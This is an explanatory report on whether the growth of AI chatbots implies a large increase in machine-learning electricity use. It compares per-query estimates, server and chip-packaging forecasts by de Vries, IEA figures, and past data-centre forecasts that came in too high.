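# Does the growth of AI chatbots mean a large increase in the energy used by machine learning?

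## What the question asks and how the energy is counted

A chatbot is a product that replies to a person's typed messages using a large language model, a program that has learned from a huge body of text how to continue a piece of writing. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the first chatbot to reach a mass public, in November 2022. By June 2026 roughly a billion people used it each week, according to *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), a guide from the research organisation Epoch AI. Language models are one branch of machine learning, the building of programs that pick up patterns from data. Other branches forecast the weather, sort photographs and subtitle videos, and they were using electricity before ChatGPT was released. Whether chatbots mean a large increase therefore depends on how much electricity they use and on the total with which that amount is compared.

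This report measures energy in watt-hours (Wh). A 10-watt bulb uses 10 Wh in an hour. A gigawatt-hour (GWh) is a billion Wh, and a terawatt-hour (TWh) is a trillion. Laboratory papers often use joules, and one watt-hour is 3,600 joules.

### How a chatbot answers

A query is one user message and the model's reply. The model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words and are, on average, roughly three-quarters of an English word long. Given a string of tokens, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the string and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is complete.

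Chatbots generate replies on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel, such as Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) or Google's tensor processing units. Generating a reply has two phases. In the first, called prefill, the chip processes the whole input at once, which normally includes the conversation so far and the operator's standing instructions as well as the user's latest message. It then stores intermediate results that record how the tokens relate to one another. In the second phase, called decode, the chip generates the reply one token at a time, and for each token it has to go back through those results and the model's billions of stored numbers (its weights).

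In *Small Talk, Big Impact*, Delavande, Pierrard and Luccioni (2026) ran a small open model on one Nvidia H100 GPU and had it answer 10,000 conversations that ended in "thank you". The GPU drew 684 watts while the model read the conversation and 293 watts while it wrote the reply, but writing usually took most of the energy because it lasted much longer. For a 1,000-token conversation and a 200-token reply, the formulas they fitted to their measurements give about 0.07 Wh for reading and 0.48 Wh for writing.

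An output token uses more energy than an input token, but the ratio depends a good deal on the software. Ruf and Detyniecki (2026), in *The Cost of Context*, found that one output token used 750 to 850 times as much energy as one input token on well-optimised software, but only about 150 to 230 times as much on a plain setup, where reading the input is itself inefficient. The fit from Delavande and colleagues gives a ratio nearer 35. All of these tests used small models and served one request at a time, whereas a commercial service processes many requests together and spreads the energy of each pass over them, so these ratios should not be applied to ChatGPT. Even so, the results consistently show that the length of the reply matters far more than the length of the question. In *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025), each extra output token took about 1.72 joules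 on an older GPU, which puts a 300-token answer at about 0.14 Wh. A reasoning model, which writes a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers, can therefore use many times the energy of an ordinary model on the same question. So can a query that triggers several separate model runs.

### Where the electricity goes

Accelerators use most of the electricity, but the servers that hold them also need ordinary processors and memory to feed them data. The operator also keeps spare machines switched on, so that a surge of users or a failure does not stop the service. Nearly all the electricity that enters these machines leaves as heat, which cooling equipment has to remove.

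The clearest breakdown of the energy used per prompt comes from Google. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that served the Gemini app in May 2025. They estimated that the median text prompt used 0.24 Wh: 0.14 Wh in the accelerators, 0.06 Wh in the host processors and memory, 0.02 Wh in idle machines, and 0.02 Wh in cooling and other building overhead. When they counted only the accelerators, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres, the estimate was 0.10 Wh. The system boundary (what a figure counts) and the choice of sites together change the answer by a factor of 2.4. Even the wider count leaves out the networks that carry the prompt to Google, the user's phone or laptop, and the training of the model.

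Building overhead varies between data centres, and Google's is below the world average. Engineers express it as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches its computers, so 1.0 would mean no overhead. Google reports 1.09 across its fleet. *Key Questions on Energy and AI* (2026), the main recent study of the subject by the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, gives a world average of 1.38 for 2025. At that average, every 100 Wh of computing requires another 38 Wh for cooling, power conversion and lighting.

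Everything so far concerns inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. Training builds the model by adjusting its weights over an enormous body of text until its predictions are good. A training run uses its energy before anyone sends the model a message, and the amount doesn't depend on how many queries the model later answers. Ostrovsky compares the energy used in the final training run of Grok 4, a model that Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025, to a year's electricity for a town of 4,000 Americans. He adds that companies use many times more computing on experiments and abandoned models than on final runs.

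There is no neutral way to decide whether to count any development energy towards chatbots, since the same model may serve a chatbot, a programming tool and a bank's customer-service line. Ostrovsky's figure of about 0.6 Wh for a message to a free chatbot includes a share of development energy, while Google's figure does not. The IEA judges that the balance of AI's energy use has already shifted decisively from training to inference, so the choice matters less than it once did.

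### Counting from queries

The simplest way to get from one query to a year's electricity is to multiply:

annual energy = users × queries per user per day × mean Wh per query × 365

This is a bottom-up estimate, and ChatGPT in mid-2025 is the best-documented case for it. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and academic economists, counted 18 billion messages a week from 700 million weekly users in July 2025, on consumer plans alone. That is about 2.6 billion messages a day, or 3.7 per user. OpenAI separately confirmed a figure of more than 2.5 billion prompts a day, according to BGR's *ChatGPT Gets Over 2.5 Billion Prompts Every Day*. The energy figure comes from a single sentence in *The Gentle Singularity*, a June 2025 blog post by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, who wrote that the average query uses about 0.34 Wh.

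The rounder figure of 2.5 billion queries a day, at 0.34 Wh each, comes to 0.85 GWh a day, or about 0.31 TWh a year. That is an average power draw of about 35 megawatts.

The weakest input to this calculation is the 0.34 Wh per query. Elsworth and colleagues point out that Altman gave neither a method nor a system boundary, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the number includes idle machines or cooling. The total is proportional to the energy per query, so at 1 Wh the same traffic would use 0.91 TWh.

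The formula needs the mean energy per query, but Google published the median, the value for a typical prompt. It did so because a small share of prompts, those with very high token counts or run on poorly utilised machines, uses a disproportionate amount of energy and pulls the mean up. The median is sensible for telling a user how much energy an ordinary message uses, but a yearly total has to include the heavy prompts. Suppose nine queries use 0.2 Wh each and a tenth uses 5 Wh. The median is 0.2 Wh and the mean is 0.68 Wh. Multiplying the mean by ten gives the 6.8 Wh that the queries used, while multiplying the median by ten gives only 2 Wh.

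### Counting from machines

A top-down estimate ignores queries and starts from the hardware: the number of servers, the power each one draws, and the hours it runs. The IEA's model works this way. It takes yearly shipments of servers from market-research firms, assumes how long each kind stays in service, and so arrives at the stock now running. A server's average power is then

(maximum power − idle power) × utilisation + idle power

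where utilisation is the share of its capacity in use. Take an invented server that draws 10 kilowatts flat out and 2 kilowatts when idle, and that runs at half its capacity. It averages 6 kilowatts, which over the 8,760 hours of a year makes 52.6 megawatt-hours, and a PUE of 1.3 raises that to about 68. A million such servers would use 68 TWh. (The IEA itself describes its model as "bottom-up", because it builds up from pieces of equipment. Next to a count of queries it is the top-down method, since it begins with every machine whatever the machine is doing.)

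This approach misses very little, because it includes servers that are training a model, testing an idea, making a video or waiting for work. But shipment records do not include a server's purpose, and utilisation and idle power are estimates, which the IEA takes largely from research on American data centres.

The two methods give totals that differ by a factor of nearly 500. The IEA's closest measure of the machine-learning sector is the AI-focused data centre, meaning one with many accelerator servers, and its figures imply that these used about 150 TWh in 2025. The query count for ChatGPT gave 0.31 TWh. Some of the gap is error, such as a per-query figure with too narrow a boundary or a wrong guess about utilisation. But no plausible correction to the figure of 0.34 Wh per query would close the gap, and neither would adding the other chatbots, since ChatGPT is probably the largest. Most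 of the difference must be work that the query count was not meant to include. It is partly unclear what that work is because, as the IEA notes, no company that has published a per-query figure has also published how it will divide its computing capacity among uses.

### Large compared with what?

The increase can be compared with three obvious totals, the largest about 200 times the smallest. The smallest is machine learning's own electricity use, approximated here by that of AI-focused data centres. The next is the electricity used by all data centres, which also host email, banking, video streaming and other online services. They used about 485 TWh in 2025, slightly more than 1.5% of the world's electricity. The largest total is therefore world electricity use, at about 31,000 TWh. The table compares each total with the electricity used by ChatGPT's text queries at their mid-2025 rate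 and with the growth in electricity use by AI-focused data centres during 2025, which was about 50 TWh at the IEA's growth rate of 50%.

| Yardstick | Use in 2025 | ChatGPT queries (0.31 TWh) | One year's growth of AI-focused data centres (about 50 TWh) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-focused data centres | about 150 TWh | 0.2% | 33% |
| All data centres | 485 TWh | 0.06% | 10% |
| World electricity | about 31,000 TWh | 0.001% | 0.2% |

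In the last column, the same 50 TWh is a third of one total and a negligible share of another, so people can quote the figure correctly and still disagree about whether it is enormous or trivial. The question is about the energy used by machine learning, so the first row is the natural comparison. The other two rows are relevant to what the growth means for power grids and the climate.

The remaining ambiguity is in the word "chatbot". Exchanging text messages was still the most typical use of ChatGPT in 2025, according to Chatterji and colleagues, and the 0.31 TWh is best read as an estimate for that kind of service. But the same products now include reasoning models, image and video generation, and agents, which carry out a task over many steps and model calls, often while the user does something else. The IEA estimates that such tasks use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as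 a simple text query. If one query in a hundred used 300 times the 0.34 Wh and the rest stayed the same, the mean would rise to about 1.36 Wh and the yearly total would quadruple, with the same number of users writing just as often. Much of the dispute depends on whether those heavy queries count as chatbot use, which is a matter of definition.

There are three positions on this question. The first is that chatbots do mean a large increase, because each reply requires many passes through a large model and about a billion people now use them. The second is that they need not, because a text query uses so little electricity, and efficiency has improved so fast, that even billions of queries a day add up to little. The third is that the AI sector's electricity use is growing fast, but mainly because of things other than text chat, such as training, video and agents.

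## The case that chatbots imply a large increase

*The growing energy footprint of artificial intelligence* (de Vries, 2023), a four-page commentary in the energy journal *Joule*, was one of the earliest attempts to put numbers on the claim that chatbots mean a large increase in energy use. Alex de Vries was a doctoral candidate at VU Amsterdam and the founder of Digiconomist, a company that researches the unintended consequences of digital trends. In the week the commentary appeared, Scientific American's *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity* described it as one of the first peer-reviewed analyses to quantify AI's growing demand.

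Until then, data centres had given people little reason to worry, because they used about 1% of the world's electricity and their consumption may have risen by only 6% between 2010 and 2018. Then ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, and Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched their own chatbots. De Vries estimated how much electricity AI might use in two ways, from the servers behind ChatGPT and from the number of AI servers that Nvidia could sell. The two estimates share almost no inputs, and one has held up much better than the other.

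### Energy per reply

In 2023 researchers knew much more about the energy use of training than of inference. De Vries cites a review of 98 papers on the environmental sustainability of AI, of which 49 concentrated on training and only 17 on inference. Published figures for the energy used to train large language models ranged from 324 megawatt-hours (MWh, a million Wh) to 1,287 MWh. The highest figure was the estimate for GPT-3, from which OpenAI developed ChatGPT.

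For inference he turned to SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry. There Patel and Ahmad (2023), in *The Inference Cost Of Search Disruption*, had calculated that OpenAI needed 3,617 of Nvidia's HGX A100 servers to run ChatGPT. Each holds eight GPUs, which makes 28,936 GPUs, and each server draws 6.5 kilowatts at full load:

3,617 servers × 6.5 kW × 24 hours ≈ 564 MWh a day

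At that rate, ChatGPT would use as much electricity in two and a third days as GPT-3's training did. De Vries took this as a sign that inference could matter more than training, though he reported evidence on both sides. Google had reported that inference used 60% of its AI energy between 2019 and 2021, while the company Hugging Face found that its model BLOOM used much less energy answering requests than in training.

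Dividing 564 MWh a day by 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh per request. De Vries wrote "at most" before that number, but people who quote it often omit those words.

Patel and Ahmad estimated these figures rather than measuring them. They did not know how many servers OpenAI ran, so they built a cost model and invited readers to challenge its assumptions. The 195 million daily requests come from multiplying 13 million daily users by 15 replies each. They also assumed a GPT-3-sized model with 175 billion parameters, replies averaging 2,000 tokens, and hardware that was idle half the time.

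Two of those assumptions make 2.9 Wh a high figure for an ordinary question. De Vries assumed that every server draws its maximum power around the clock, although in the underlying model the servers are idle half the time. If an idle server drew a fifth of its maximum, the result would fall to about 1.7 Wh. The assumed reply length of 2,000 tokens matters more. That is about 1,500 words, several times longer than most answers to a simple question. At the same energy per token, a 300-token reply would use about 0.43 Wh. However, the estimate leaves out cooling, which would raise all of these figures.

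De Vries offered two cross-checks, and neither is strong. The first started from a remark by Alphabet's chairman that an exchange with a language model probably cost ten times as much as a keyword search. Google had put a search at 0.3 Wh, so de Vries inferred about 3 Wh per exchange. But the chairman was talking about cost in general, and Google's figure dates from 2009. The second, BLOOM, is a better comparison because Hugging Face reported its actual consumption, which was 914 kWh for 230,768 requests, or 3.96 Wh each. But BLOOM handled only about 0.1% of the requests that Patel and Ahmad assumed for a single day of ChatGPT, so it probably spread the power of its idle machines over far fewer replies.

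### Every Google search as a chatbot reply

The commentary includes a thought experiment in which Google answers every search with a language model. Patel and Ahmad had estimated that this would take 512,821 servers with a total of 4.1 million GPUs. At 6.5 kilowatts each, those servers would use 80 GWh a day, or 29.2 TWh a year, about as much as Ireland. Google used 18.3 TWh in total in 2021, and AI accounted for 10% to 15% of that. Another firm, New Street Research, estimated that Google would need about 400,000 servers, which would use 62.4 GWh a day, or 22.8 TWh a year.

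De Vries then divided both daily totals by 9 billion searches a day and got 6.9 to 8.9 Wh per request. The upper figure is about three times the 2.9 Wh he had derived for ChatGPT. This is odd because both estimates are based on the same analysts' work, the same server and the same kind of reply.

The explanation lies in the number of searches. Patel and Ahmad assumed that Google handled about 320,000 searches a second, or 27.6 billion a day. Spread over that many searches, 80 GWh comes to 2.9 Wh each. Their server count for Google is in fact their ChatGPT count multiplied by 142, which is the ratio of 27.6 billion to 195 million. De Vries took a server count that rested on one traffic figure and divided its electricity by another figure a third as large. So the 8.9 Wh is an artefact and tells us nothing about how heavy a search reply would be. (He does not give New Street's traffic assumption,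 so a reader cannot correct the 6.9 Wh in the same way.)

The mismatch also affects the yearly total. If Google handled 9 billion searches a day and each reply used 2.9 Wh, the replies would use 26 GWh a day, or about 9.5 TWh a year, a third of the published figure. The lower traffic number also looks more plausible, since the IEA treats 10 billion a day as comparable to all internet searches worldwide.

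De Vries presented the 29.2 TWh as a worst case and explained why it was unlikely. Nvidia could not have delivered half a million such servers quickly, and they would have cost Google around $100 billion, or $33 billion a year if written off over three years. He estimated Google Search's annual operating profit at about $42 billion, so the servers alone would have used up most of it, before any spending on electricity. Patel and Ahmad wrote that the scenario was "never going to happen".

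### Counting the servers Nvidia would sell

De Vries considered it "more pragmatic" to estimate energy use from server sales. Nvidia had an estimated 95% of the market for AI servers in 2023 and expected to deliver about 100,000 of them that year. An older DGX A100 server draws 6.5 kilowatts at full load and a newer DGX H100 draws 10.2, so a year's deliveries would draw between 650 and 1,020 megawatts. Running continuously at full load, they would use 5.7 to 8.9 TWh a year. He called this almost negligible compared with the 205 TWh that he took as the historical annual consumption of all data centres.

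The forecast for 2027 was larger by a factor of 15. One analyst expected Nvidia to be shipping 1.5 million AI servers by then, even with a smaller share of the market. Assuming that the new machines would draw about as much as the old ones, de Vries calculated:

1.5 million servers × 6.5 to 10.2 kW = 9.75 to 15.3 GW

9.75 to 15.3 GW × 8,760 hours = 85.4 to 134.0 TWh a year

He called this a significant contribution to data centres' electricity use, but he also gave the main reasons for doubting the figure. Servers rarely run at full load, which would lower it, and cooling and other overheads would raise it. Supply might also hold Nvidia back. Its chips depend on a packaging process at the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which was struggling to expand capacity and did not expect volume production at a new plant until 2027.

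De Vries acknowledged that better hardware and software could reduce the total. Google's GLaM model had seven times as many parameters as GPT-3 but took 2.8 times less energy to train, only 18 months later. But he argued that such savings tend to lead to more use. He cited the Jevons paradox, the 1865 observation that greater efficiency can raise total consumption, and suggested that the AI boom of 2022 and 2023 might be an example. He added that developers can use an efficiency gain to build a better model, because small improvements in accuracy often take a great deal of energy and become worthwhile once computing is cheaper. Efficient models can also run on ordinary graphics cards, which brings idle hardware back into use. When the cryptocurrency Ethereum stopped mining in 2022, it left behind GPUs that had drawn up to 9.21 GW. If a fifth of that capacity moved to AI, it would add up to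 16.1 TWh a year.

De Vries described what could happen, with little evidence of how large any of the effects would be. His conclusion was more cautious than the headlines suggested. He thought that supply would restrain growth in the near term, that efficiency gains were unlikely to offset it in the long term, and that developers should ask whether an application needed AI at all.

### Estimating demand from chip packaging

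Two years later de Vries, who now publishes as Alex de Vries-Gao, replaced the sales forecast with a count of chips that the industry had already made. He needed an indirect method because the companies had become less open. Google had published AI's share of its energy use for 2019 to 2021 but later called separating AI from other work "not meaningful". The European Union's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to disclose the energy used for training but not for inference.

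*Artificial intelligence* (de Vries-Gao, 2025) estimates the number of accelerators produced from a bottleneck in their manufacture, the packaging step. Almost every leading accelerator, whether from Nvidia, AMD or Google, sits in the same package as its high-speed memory, and TSMC does most of this packaging with a process called CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate). The processor and memory sit on a thin slab of silicon, the interposer, which TSMC cuts from a round wafer 300 millimetres across. The size of the interposer and the number of wafers are therefore enough to calculate how many accelerators TSMC packaged. TSMC said throughout 2023 and 2024 that it could not meet demand, so its capacity is a fair guide to its output.

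Analysts estimated that capacity at about 126,500 wafers in 2023 and 327,400 in 2024. They assigned 44% of it to Nvidia and 8% to AMD in 2023, and 48% and 10% in 2024. De Vries-Gao used these estimates to calculate the number of chips, then multiplied that number by each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it draws in sustained use.

| Chip family and year | Wafers | Chips per wafer | Chips | Design power per chip | Total power |
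|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Ampere, 2023 | 27,642 | 28 | 773,976 | 400 W | 0.31 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2023 | 27,642 | 29 | 801,618 | 700 W | 0.56 GW |
| AMD MI200, 2023 | 10,442 | 16 | 167,072 | 500 W | 0.08 GW |
| Nvidia Hopper, 2024 | 115,059 | 29 | 3,336,771 | 700 W | 2.34 GW |
| Nvidia Blackwell, 2024 | 43,000 | 7 | 301,000 | 700 W | 0.21 GW |
| AMD MI300, 2024 | 32,774 | 12 | 393,288 | 750 W | 0.29 GW |

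At full power, the Nvidia and AMD accelerators draw 3.8 GW in total. The two companies used 57% of TSMC's packaging capacity, so if the other customers' chips draw power in proportion, the total for all customers is 6.7 GW. A complete server draws at least 79% more than its accelerators, which raises the totals to 6.8 GW for Nvidia and AMD systems and 12.0 GW for all customers' systems. De Vries-Gao assumed that the machines run at 65% of full power in buildings with a PUE of 1.2. That gives 5.3 to 9.4 GW, or 46 to 82 TWh over a year, equal to 11% to 20% of the electricity that all data centres used in 2024.

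He then projected that if TSMC doubled its packaging capacity again in 2025, as planned, and power demand rose with it, all the AI systems made since the start of 2023 would draw 23 GW by the end of that year. Data centres had drawn an average of about twice that in 2024. His university announced the study under the headline *AI rapidly on its way to becoming the largest energy consumer* (2025), which is a considerable overstatement, since 23 GW drawn all year would be well under 1% of the world's electricity.

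The estimate has several weaknesses, most of which de Vries-Gao names himself. The wafer counts come from analysts with proprietary models. He had to guess at the 43% of capacity that went to other customers, because companies such as Google do not publish the specifications of their own chips. He assumed seven Blackwell chips per wafer, while Morgan Stanley had assumed 14. Within the ranges of utilisation and PUE he considers reasonable, the 12.0 GW of hardware could draw about 7.3 to 11.7 GW. A chip that TSMC has packaged may also still be in a warehouse until a data centre has enough power to run it.

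Before the study appeared, Koomey (2024) warned about this type of work in *Our new article in Joule*, which introduces a paper he wrote with two colleagues. He said that without better data, analysts might have to take shortcuts that are more uncertain and explain less. Explaining less is a particular problem here, since wafer counts, like shipment records, do not show what people use the hardware for.

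In a December 2025 follow-up, *The carbon and water footprints of data centers*, de Vries-Gao (2025) converted the same range of 9.4 to 23 GW into carbon emissions of 32.6 to 79.7 million tonnes for 2025. The upper estimate is flawed because it applies the 23 GW he expected at the end of the year to all twelve months. The paper's survey of eleven large technology companies is more useful, and shows that none of them reports electricity use for AI separately. Amazon does not publish its total electricity consumption either, and ByteDance and CoreWeave publish no environmental reports.

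### How the estimates have held up

De Vries's figure of 2.9 Wh is too high for an ordinary query today. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) gives Epoch AI's estimate of about 0.3 Wh for a typical ChatGPT query alongside figures from Google and Altman, and all three are about a tenth of de Vries's. Whether 2.9 Wh was already wrong in early 2023 is harder to judge, because the software was less efficient then and OpenAI has never published a figure for that period. The assumption of 2,000-token replies suggests it was high even then.

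If simple AI text queries replaced every conventional internet search, they would use less than 4 TWh a year, according to the IEA. De Vries's figure for the search scenario, 29.2 TWh, is more than seven times as high. He meant it as an upper limit, so the IEA's estimate does not refute him, but his figure is too high to use as a forecast.

The server forecast, by contrast, was too low. De Vries projected 85 to 134 TWh for 2027, but Our World in Data reports an IEA estimate of 155 TWh for AI-focused data centres in 2025, already above his range.

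The two figures do not count the same things, though. De Vries counted one year's deliveries from one company, running at full power and without cooling. The IEA counts whole buildings, including every manufacturer's accelerators still in service, cooling and ordinary equipment. Servers use only about 60% of the electricity in modern data centres on average, according to the IEA's *Energy demand from AI*. The largest difference is probably that De Vries left out earlier deliveries. Servers last for several years, so most of those delivered in 2025 and 2026 will still be running in 2027. In the other direction, de Vries-Gao's own later assumptions of 65% utilisation and a PUE of 1.2 would cut the 2023 range to 67 to 105 TWh.

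De Vries's forecast of 9.75 to 15.3 GW covered one year's deliveries from Nvidia alone, so it is fairer to compare it with other estimates of annual deliveries. The IEA cites analysts who think the supply of high-bandwidth memory will limit deliveries of AI servers from all manufacturers to about 25 GW a year through 2027. If deliveries reached that limit and Nvidia supplied about 60% of them, its share would match the top of his range. If it supplied more, his forecast would be too low. His forecast of deliveries may therefore be roughly right or somewhat low, but it was much too low as an estimate of all AI electricity in 2027.

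His later work helps to explain why. The wafer count implies that TSMC packaged nearly 1.6 million Nvidia accelerators in 2023, enough for almost 200,000 eight-GPU servers, twice as many as he had assumed would be delivered that year. Packaging was a bottleneck, as he had said, but TSMC more than doubled its capacity in 2024. His 2023 calculation had also held power per server at the level of older models, while the design power of an accelerator rose from 400 watts for Ampere to as much as 1,000 for Blackwell.

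The 2025 study has done better so far. Its range of 11% to 20% of data-centre electricity includes the IEA's 2024 estimate of 15%. If power demand rose steadily from 9.4 GW at the start of 2025 to 23 GW at the end, it would average about 16 GW, or 142 TWh over the year, reasonably close to the IEA's 155 TWh. This agreement is encouraging, but the estimates are not fully independent because the IEA also works from hardware shipments. De Vries-Gao points out that the IEA's shipment data come largely from proprietary datasets that outsiders cannot check.

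De Vries's estimate of 2.9 Wh for an ordinary query was too high by roughly a factor of ten, while his forecast for the sector was, if anything, too low. Both can be true because the sector forecast is a top-down estimate based on servers and does not use the energy per query. The error in the query estimate is therefore no reason to dismiss the forecast, and the size of the total does not prove that each query uses a lot of energy.

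Even a figure of 2.9 Wh per query, which nearly everyone now considers too high, does not produce a large total. At that rate, the 2.5 billion daily prompts that OpenAI reported in mid-2025 would use about 2.6 TWh a year, less than 2% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025.

The remaining argument is that chatbots could be responsible for a large increase without using much of the electricity themselves, because their success led companies to buy the hardware. De Vries-Gao writes that ChatGPT's release triggered the growth in demand for AI applications, and in 2023 he wrote that its success pushed Microsoft and Alphabet to invest. This explanation is plausible, but neither of his methods can test it. Testing it would require knowing what companies bought their accelerators for, and the companies in his survey do not even disclose how much of their electricity goes to AI.

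## The case that chatbot growth need not mean a large increase

Even the high figure of 2.9 Wh per query gave ChatGPT a yearly total of only about 2.6 TWh. People who doubt that chatbots mean a large increase rely on calculations like this one. They also point out that analysts have predicted runaway growth in computing's electricity use several times before, and that efficiency gains offset nearly all of that growth in the 2010s. The calculations for chatbots alone have held up well, but the historical argument concerns data centres as a whole and is weaker now than it was in 2020.

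### The arithmetic

The IEA's figure of less than 4 TWh a year, for a world in which chatbots answer every internet search, comes from a short sum. It assumes 10 billion queries a day, four times what ChatGPT was handling in mid-2025. Published figures for a text query lie around 0.3 Wh (a Microsoft Research team's median for very large models, 0.34 Wh, matches Altman's average). The IEA allows 1 Wh, which it describes as a generous average, to leave room for heavier work such as reasoning and image generation. The rest is multiplication:

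10 billion queries × 1 Wh = 10 GWh a day

10 GWh × 365 days = 3.65 TWh a year

That is about 0.75% of the 485 TWh that all data centres used in 2025. The data scientist Hannah Ritchie, in *How much electricity does AI consume?*, calculates that it is about 2% of the 155 TWh used by AI-focused data centres.

Large errors in the inputs would not change the conclusion. At De Vries's 2.9 Wh per query, 10 billion queries a day would use 10.6 TWh a year. The electricity use of AI-focused data centres grew by about 50 TWh in 2025 alone. For chatbots to match that increase, the average query would have to use nearly 14 Wh, 40 times Altman's figure, or people would have to send about 137 billion queries a day at 1 Wh each, some 17 for every person alive.

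The sum leaves out training, but including it does not seem to make much difference either. At Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh per message, which includes a share of development energy, 10 billion messages a day would use 2.2 TWh a year.

Ostrovsky applies the same reasoning to a single home. An average American household uses around 29,000 Wh a day, and 1% of that would power 483 messages at 0.6 Wh each, which he rounds to "over 400". The average ChatGPT user sends 3.7 messages a day, which use 2.2 Wh, or less than 0.01% of the household's total. More than 90% of Americans who use AI use free chatbots.

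The household comparison is good evidence that an individual need not feel guilty about asking a chatbot a question. By itself it doesn't show that total energy use is small, because a tiny amount multiplied by a billion people could still be a lot. In this case the total isn't large, since a billion people sending 3.7 messages a day at 0.6 Wh each would use about 0.8 TWh a year.

### Forecasts that came in too high

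In May 1999 Forbes ran an article by Peter Huber and Mark Mills called "Dig more coal—the PCs are coming". *Exchanges between Mark Mills and Amory Lovins about the electricity used by the Internet* (Mills and Lovins, 1999) reprints it along with the dispute that followed. Huber and Mills estimated that the internet already used 290 TWh a year, about 8% of American electricity, and that computers that were not online brought the share to 13%. They forecast that the digital economy would use half of the country's electricity within ten years. They knew that chips were becoming more efficient, but argued that demand for computing was growing faster. De Vries makes much the same argument about AI.

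Their inputs were badly wrong. They assumed that a typical PC and its peripherals needed about 1,000 watts. Bruce Nordman and Alan Meier of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory wrote to Forbes, with two colleagues from industry and government, that a PC and monitor needed about 150 watts and that the article had counted twice as many business PCs as existed. Amory Lovins, a longtime advocate of energy efficiency, pointed out that Mills was science adviser to a group created by the coal industry's Western Fuels Association. That December, the Berkeley laboratory published *Initial comments on 'The Internet Begins with Coal'* (1999), a memo on Mills's underlying report. Using measured data, its researchers cut his total by about a factor of eight, which would lower the share of American electricity from 8% to roughly 1%.

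A presentation to NASEO, the association of American state energy officials, compared the forecast with the actual figure for 2010, when data centres used about 2% of the country's electricity. The comparison is a little unfair, since Huber and Mills were also counting desktop computers, networks and chip factories, but including these would not raise the figure from 2% to half.

The other forecast that people often cite is in *On Global Electricity Usage of Communication Technology* (Andrae and Edler, 2015). Andrae and Edler started with data centres' electricity use in 2010. For each later year, they multiplied the previous year's figure by the growth in data traffic and subtracted an assumed efficiency gain. Traffic grew by about 25% a year. The efficiency gain was 15% a year in their best case, 10% in the expected case and 5% in the worst, and 5% in every case from 2022. The forecast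 total rose steeply because traffic grew so much faster than efficiency.

Andrae and Edler's worst case was about 8,000 TWh for data centres in 2030, or 13% of the world's electricity. Their expected case was 2,967 TWh, which the International Institute of Refrigeration reported in *Data centres electricity consumption expected to soar by 2030*. Their best case, going by their traffic and efficiency figures, was about 1,100 TWh. They called the worst case "exorbitant" and thought the laws of economics would probably prevent it. They expected an outcome between the best case and the expected one. Both alarmed and dismissive writers have wrongly treated 8,000 TWh as their prediction. According to DCD, a trade publication for the data-centre industry, Andrae has since lowered his projections, but people still quote the old ones out of context.

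Even so, the 2015 paper badly overestimated near-term use. It projected that data centres would use as much as 1,200 TWh in 2020, while later studies that counted equipment estimated about 200 TWh. Mytton (2025) wrote in *Data center energy and AI in 2025* that the projection had proved completely wrong. But the IEA now expects data centres to use 950 TWh in 2030, which is not far below the 2015 paper's best case. Much of the growth will come from AI servers, which Andrae and Edler did not foresee.

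Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, gave another example in Physics Today's *Will AI's growth create an explosion of energy consumption?* (2024). In 2019 a French think tank claimed that watching Netflix for half an hour had the carbon footprint of driving 6.4 kilometres. The right distance was between 9 and 91 metres, as the French think tank later acknowledged. Masanet and Lei (2020), in *How much energy do data centers really use?*, showed how a simple check reveals the error. If the claim were true, the data centres behind Netflix would have used about 370 TWh a year, 1.8 times as much as all the data centres in the world.

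Method had a lot to do with these failures. Kamiya and Coroamă's *Data Centre Energy Use* (2025) reviewed more than 100 publications and graded the quality of each. The studies with the lowest grade all extrapolated from a proxy such as internet traffic, and their estimates of data centre energy use in 2023 ranged from 480 to 2,000 TWh. Highly graded studies gave estimates of 210 to 440 TWh, and Kamiya and Coroamă's own estimate was 300 to 380 TWh.

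The failure of past forecasts that extrapolated from traffic is weak evidence against today's forecasts, because the IEA and de Vries-Gao start from servers and chips that manufacturers have made or expect to ship. Forecasts can also be too low, as de Vries's 2023 projection for AI servers was. Kamiya and Coroamă, who are strong critics of bad forecasts, still think that AI will plausibly use 200 to 400 TWh in data centres by 2030.

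### How data centres kept their electricity use flat

The best historical evidence for the modest view is a paper in *Science*. Masanet, Shehabi and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating global data center energy-use estimates*, rebuilt the world total from the stock of equipment in data centres and the way operators ran it. They found that electricity use had risen from 194 TWh in 2010 to 205 TWh in 2018, an increase of about 6%, while the amount of computing had multiplied. One of the authors, Koomey (2020), in *Our article on changes in data center electricity use from 2010 to 2018*, listed the main changes:

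| Data centres worldwide | 2018 compared with 2010 |
|---|---|
| Compute instances (applications' virtual machines) | 6.5 times |
| Storage capacity | 26 times |
| Data traffic | 11 times |
| Physical servers | 1.3 times |
| Energy per unit of storage | about one tenth |
| Power usage effectiveness | down 25% |
| Total electricity | 1.06 times |

Computing rose to 6.5 times its 2010 level on 1.3 times as many servers, so each server hosted about five times as many applications. Operators achieved this with virtualisation, software that divides one physical machine into several that each behave like a separate computer. This saves energy because a server draws power even when idle. The invented server from earlier draws 10 kilowatts at full load and 2 kilowatts when idle. Five of them, each working at a tenth of capacity, draw 2.8 kilowatts apiece, or 14 in total, while one server doing the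 same work at half capacity draws 6.

Servers also improved, and came to need only a quarter as much energy for the same amount of computing. Companies moved their applications from their own server rooms to very large cloud facilities, which cool their machines far more efficiently. According to the IEA, cooling takes about 7% of the electricity in an efficient facility of this kind and over 30% in a less efficient company data centre. With 30% more servers and a power usage effectiveness 25% lower, total electricity use would have stayed almost level if the average server had drawn the same power as before.

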